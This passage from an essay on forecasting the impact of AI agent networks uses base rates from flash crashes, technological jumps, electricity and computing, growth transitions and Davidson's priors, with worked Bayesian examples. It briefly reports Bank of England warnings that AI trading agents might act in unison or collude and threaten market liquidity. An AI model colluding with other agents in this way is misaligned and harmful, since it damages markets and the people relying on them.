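In *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) compared the Flash Crash with later episodes in US government bonds on 15 October 2014, the Swiss franc in January 2015, shares on 24 August 2015 and the pound on 7 October 2016. Economic news clearly caused the franc's move, so it does not count here. That leaves three similar events in the 6.4 years after the Flash Crash, or about 0.47 a year. At that rate, the illustrative chance of at least one more in any three years is 1 − e^(−1.4), or about 75%. The BIS chose these episodes as examples, so the true rate could be higher.

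The pound's fall shows why such events are hard to stop. Shortly after midnight in London, the pound dropped from $1.26 to below $1.15 in 38 seconds. Automatic hedging and orders to sell at preset prices probably added to the fall. The futures exchange paused trading, as it had in 2010, but the pause may have made the fall worse. Other trading platforms stayed open, but many firms' programs relied on the exchange for prices and withdrew when it paused. An open network of agents would have the same weakness if one platform could stop while the others kept running.

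Much smaller events are common. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) found 18,520 crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than a second. That is at least a dozen per trading day across the market. The paper interprets them as evidence that markets had abruptly entered an "all-machine phase" too fast for people to intervene.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, give a simpler explanation. They counted price moves of more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds in 100 heavily traded US stocks, and found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 events, 444 were in American Airlines stock on one day, when a surge of buying forced traders who had bet against certain shares to buy them back. Most events happened when few orders were waiting, so even a modest trade could move the price a long way. Henrichs and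 colleagues therefore think a temporary shortage of orders, rather than programs reacting to one another, caused many of these events. If so, many of them fail the strict test for an emergent effect, and the count of 18,520 greatly overstates how often programs set off cascades.

Bank of England officials have warned that AI agents could add to the problem. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). In November, her colleague Jonathan Hall added that such agents might collude and threaten market liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Neither article reports a crash that AI agents have caused.

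Flash events in financial markets suggest a fairly high probability of brief failures wherever fast agents trade with one another, but they don't support forecasts of new capability. The BIS found that these events had generally been short-lived and had no immediate consequences for financial stability, and no major institution suffered material losses in the pound's flash crash. However, financial markets have rules for pausing or cancelling trades, and a network of agents that control something else might lack similar safeguards.

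### Jumps in technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. The researchers measured how many years of progress at the trend's past rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly represented more than 100 years of progress.

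| Date | Event | Change |
|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure from about 13 to 62.5 metres |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Ship about five times as heavy as any before |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Short message in hours instead of over a week |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Much faster, and it kept working |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Shell reached 25 miles up instead of about one |
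| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | About four times as fast as the best liner |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest span nearly doubled |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | From about 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours |
| 1987 | The superconductor YBCO | Worked at over 90 kelvin instead of about 30 |

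Grace calculates an average of 0.001 such jumps per trend per year, which gives an illustrative 0.3% chance of a jump in one trend over three years. The chance of a jump in at least one of 50 trends over the same period is 14%, if the trends are independent (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰). Counting by new records instead of years also raises the estimate. About 1.4% of new data points were large jumps, so a measure with four new records a year would have an illustrative 16% chance over three years. Naming the measure in advance is therefore important.

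These rates are probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers mostly studied trends that someone had suggested contained a jump. The rates may also be a poor guide to AI. If a measure of AI doubles every year, a century of progress means 100 doublings, so even a very large advance would fall short of a century's progress. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, showed no substantial jump.

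Some of the ten jumps came from gradual improvements. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. By then, they were already far faster than ships. Agent networks could follow a similar pattern if their agents gradually become more reliable until a long project suddenly becomes feasible. People tracking reliability could then predict the change, as people tracking the range and speed of rockets could have predicted the jump in 1957.

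A large jump also does not imply a large effect on society. The *Great Eastern* never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin did have an enormous effect, but Grace's team found no jump in the measures of syphilis they checked. On average, large jumps accounted for only 14% of the total progress in a trend.

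Jumps may still be a useful warning that the rate of progress is changing. That rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Recent AI progress looks more like a change of pace than a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. An MIT study of thousands of work tasks found a rapid but smooth rise in AI performance, as HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026) reported. Neither result separates the effects of agent networks from those of single models.

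### Electricity and computing

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and keep improving, such as steam power, electricity or the computer. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 in human history. Of these, 14 date from the late 18th century or later, a rate of about one every 16 or 17 years over that period. None of the 14 raised world economic growth to close to 10% a year within a decade of its introduction.

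The gains came late even from the most important ones:

- **Steam.** James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that steam's contribution to British growth peaked about a century later.
- **Electricity.** Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and about half by 1920. Factory productivity surged in the 1920s, some 40 years after the power stations opened.
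- **Computing.** Intel began selling the first commercial microprocessor in 1971. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth did not pick up strongly until about 1995, 24 years after the microprocessor.

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with electric power and explained why factories were slow to benefit from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and build lighter, single-storey factories. But owners often waited to make this change until an old factory was worth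 replacing.

The delays have shortened from about 100 years to 40 and then 24. If the delay for agents were half the last figure, and the count started in 2023, when language-model agents first attracted wide attention, the gains would arrive around 2035. But three cases are far too few to establish a law, and the result depends on which invention the count starts from. If the computing count started with the first commercial computers, around 1950, the delay would be about 45 years, and delays would not have shortened since electricity.

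Laplace's rule estimates a probability by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With zero cases out of 14, it gives an illustrative chance of 1/16, or about 6%, that the next such technology transforms the economy within a decade. This estimate covers AI as a whole, so the chance for networks of agents alone would be no higher.

This class is the most informative about how long firms need to reorganise, but less so when the technology itself could help with the reorganising. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign factories, agents can already rewrite some of the software a firm needs to use them. How much this shortens the delay depends on how much of the remaining work is physical, legal or a matter of trust.

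### Changes in the world's growth rate

Only changes in long-run growth are as large as the changes in the most ambitious forecasts. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of estimated world output as three phases: hunting, farming and industry. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Output grew a few hundredfold in each phase, and roughly a hundred times faster in each new phase than in the one before. Hanson thought this "weakly suggests" that a new phase could begin within a century and double output in days.

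Two transitions in 10,000 years, or one every 5,000, give an illustrative 0.06% chance of another in any three years. But calendar time may be the wrong measure, since much more happens in a modern year than in a Stone Age one. We could instead count growth in world output, which rose a few hundredfold between transitions, or about eight doublings. At 3% annual growth, three years contain 0.13 doublings, which gives an illustrative chance of 1.6%. Switching from years to doublings thus raises the estimate more than 25-fold without any new evidence about AI.

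The data are also very uncertain. Economists have to infer world output in 5000 BC largely from rough population estimates, and they don't agree that separate phases of growth existed. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same history could reflect continuous acceleration instead of new modes. In that case, counting transitions makes little sense, and a forecaster would have to ask why growth has stopped accelerating.

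Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900 with no sign of speeding up, according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*. That report sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year, three times the one used here. *Modeling the human trajectory*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. A century of steady growth is therefore evidence against an imminent change but does not rule one out.

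The industrial revolution also took generations. Britain's growth rose gradually, and other countries followed decades later. A forecaster who cites it as a precedent for a transformation by 2029 is relying on the size of the change, even though it happened much more slowly than the forecast requires.

### A starting probability for an event with no precedent

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, developed a method for estimating probabilities when history is only a loose guide, and applied it to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). A prior is a probability assigned before considering the evidence. Davidson's priors are "semi-informative" because they are based on a few facts, such as when research began and how often comparable projects succeed, but not on how close current AI seems to AGI.

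Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method as a series of trials, each of which either succeeds or fails. If every year is one trial, the forecaster chooses *p*, the chance of success in the first year. After *n* years without success, the chance in the next year is:

1 / (1/*p* + *n*)

A starting value of 1/100 is equivalent to imagining 100 earlier years with one success. Each real year without success adds one to the total, so after four such years the chance is 1 in 104. The chance falls because repeated failure suggests that the task is harder than the forecaster thought.

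Agent networks had no transformative effect in the four years from 2023 to 2026. If the chance of one in the first year is set at *p* = 1/100, the chance that 2027, 2028 and 2029 also pass without one is 103/104 × 104/105 × 105/106 = 103/106, which gives an illustrative 2.8% chance of a transformative effect in those three years. With *p* = 1/2, the chance of no effect is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 5/8, which gives 37.5%. In general, after *n* years without an effect, the chance of one in the next *m* years is *m*/(1/*p* + *n* + *m* − 1).

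The table gives illustrative results for different starting assumptions. The last column counts from 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field.

| First-year chance | 2027–2029, counting from 2023 | 2027–2029, counting from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 37.5% | 4.0% |
| 1/10 | 18.8% | 3.6% |
| 1/100 | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

When the count starts in 2023, the forecast depends mostly on the starting assumption. Four uneventful years halve the most optimistic forecast, from 75% to 37.5%, but lower the 1/100 forecast only from 2.9% to 2.8%. When the count starts in 1956, there are enough uneventful years to bring the first two rows close together. Starting in 1956 makes sense for AI in general, but less so for networks of language-model agents, which could not exist then.

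A forecaster who can't choose between two starting values can use both and update their weights each year. Suppose 1/2 and 1/100 seem equally plausible at the start of 2023. Four years without an event would have a 20% chance under the first and a 96% chance under the second, so the first value's weight falls from 50% to 17%. The two values give separate forecasts of 37.5% and 2.8% for 2027–2029, and applying the updated weights gives an illustrative combined forecast of 8.8%. Weighting the forecasts equally would give 20%, but that would not account for the four years without an event.

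A year may also be the wrong unit for a trial. Davidson considered counting researcher-years or the computing power used to develop AI, both of which have grown quickly. If each of the next three years contained as many attempts as four past years, there would be 12 trials instead of three, and the illustrative forecast with *p* = 1/100 would rise from 2.8% to 10.4%. Davidson's own central estimate in 2021 was about 8% for AGI by 2036, and other plausible choices gave between 1% and 18%. That estimate is for AGI in any form, and it predates the advances that most forecasters underestimated.

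One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* called the central assumption "useless" because research has no clear first trial and therefore no sensible probability of success in it. This is a fair criticism of the model as a description of research, since progress builds up over time rather than coming from separate random trials. The formula is more useful for checking consistency. A forecaster who gives 40% for the next three years can work out what starting assumption this implies and decide whether they believe it.

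### Moving the estimate with evidence

A forecaster should adjust the prior according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the prior probability that agent networks will have a transformative effect by the end of 2029 is 3%. A new experiment gives a result that would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

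Out of 1,000 such situations, the claim is true in 30 and false in 970. The result appears in 18 of the true cases (60% of 30) and 194 of the false ones (20% of 970). The claim is true in 18 of the 212 cases where the result appears, so the illustrative probability rises from 3% to 8.5%. It remains low because most of the cases with this result are still ones where the claim is false.

Evidence that is about equally likely whether or not agent networks turn out to be transformative should change the probability very little. Millions of registered agents on a website, for example, were to be expected in either case. The absence of evidence that the claim predicts should lower the probability. If thriving trade between strangers' agents by late 2026 was somewhat more likely under the claim, its absence might be 0.8 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The illustrative 3%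 would then fall to 2.4%.

The likelihood ratio is hard to judge. An impressive result from a large team of agents may be much more likely if AI is powerful, but only slightly more likely if communication between agents is what makes it powerful. A forecaster who uses the first ratio to update on the second claim will become far too confident in it.

### Why two successes may count as one

A second, independent piece of evidence that was also three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the illustrative probability from 8.5% to about 22%. Five such pieces in total would raise it from 3% to 88%. Treating five announcements from one laboratory as independent evidence would be a serious mistake.

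Teams at the same laboratory usually share a model, coordination software, staff and a preference for tasks that a computer can check. Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also built on the first, so once the first run had succeeded, the second was likely to succeed whether or not large teams have any general advantage. If the second success was only 1.2 times as likely with the claim true as with it false, the two runs together raise the illustrative probability from 3% to 10%, compared with 22% if the runs were independent evidence.

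Companies also choose which results to announce. Suppose a laboratory tries ten large team projects, and each has a 20% chance of an impressive success even if communication adds nothing. The laboratory then has an 89% chance of at least one success to announce. Its announcement would be weak evidence that communication helps, because it would probably have appeared anyway. A result from another laboratory, with a different model and a test registered in advance, would deserve much more weight than another success of the same kind.

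### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters estimate the chance of a transformation by listing everything that has to happen and multiplying the probabilities. This guards against believing a detailed story just because each part sounds plausible. But a long enough list can make almost anything look impossible. For example, ten steps at 80% each give about 11%, but splitting every step in two and giving each half 80% lowers the result to about 1%.

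The usual mistake is to treat the obstacles as independent, when they tend to be overcome together because they have a common cause. Suppose ten obstacles, such as cost, trust and reliability, each have a 70% chance of being overcome. If they are independent, the chance of overcoming all ten is about 2.8%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance of much better AI, which would raise the chance for each obstacle to 95%, and that otherwise the chance is about 59%. Each obstacle still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of overcoming all ten is about 18%, more than six times as high.

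Forecasters should estimate the probability of each step in a chain assuming that the earlier steps have already happened. They also have to add the probability of reaching the same outcome by other routes, since a list of steps normally describes only one. Better models could remove several of a network's obstacles at once, but they could also make the network unnecessary.

### If nothing in history resembles AI agents

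The case against using base rates is stronger for some classes of change than for others. Electric motors did not design better motors, and farmers could not quickly make many copies of their most skilled worker. Agents might do the equivalent of both, which could remove the delays that made past transformations slow. The average length of those delays would then be misleading. The objection is much weaker for flash crashes, where programs with different owners were already interacting faster than people could follow.

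A forecaster who drops base rates still needs a starting point. Choosing 50% because nobody knows builds in an assumption about timing. The same ignorance would justify 50% for a transformation by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2029, and these can all be right only if there is no chance of it first happening in 2028 or 2029. Starting from a vivid scenario instead means trusting that its author left nothing out, which authors have no obvious way to check.

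Davidson's method at least makes the starting point explicit, so others can dispute it. Coefficient Giving also describes an "ignorance perspective" on growth, in which past acceleration is a reason to give some probability to future acceleration, even if we distrust every detailed theory of why it happened. On this view, the lack of a good precedent is a reason to widen the range of forecasts, but not to favour high ones.

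A forecaster can also give the objection partial weight. For illustration, suppose there is an 80% chance that past cases are a good guide, which would put the probability of transformation by 2029 at 1%, and a 20% chance that agents break the pattern, which would put it at 20%. The combined forecast is 4.8%. Four of those 4.8 percentage points come from the possibility that agents break the pattern, so the most useful evidence would show whether agents are shortening the delays that slowed earlier technologies.
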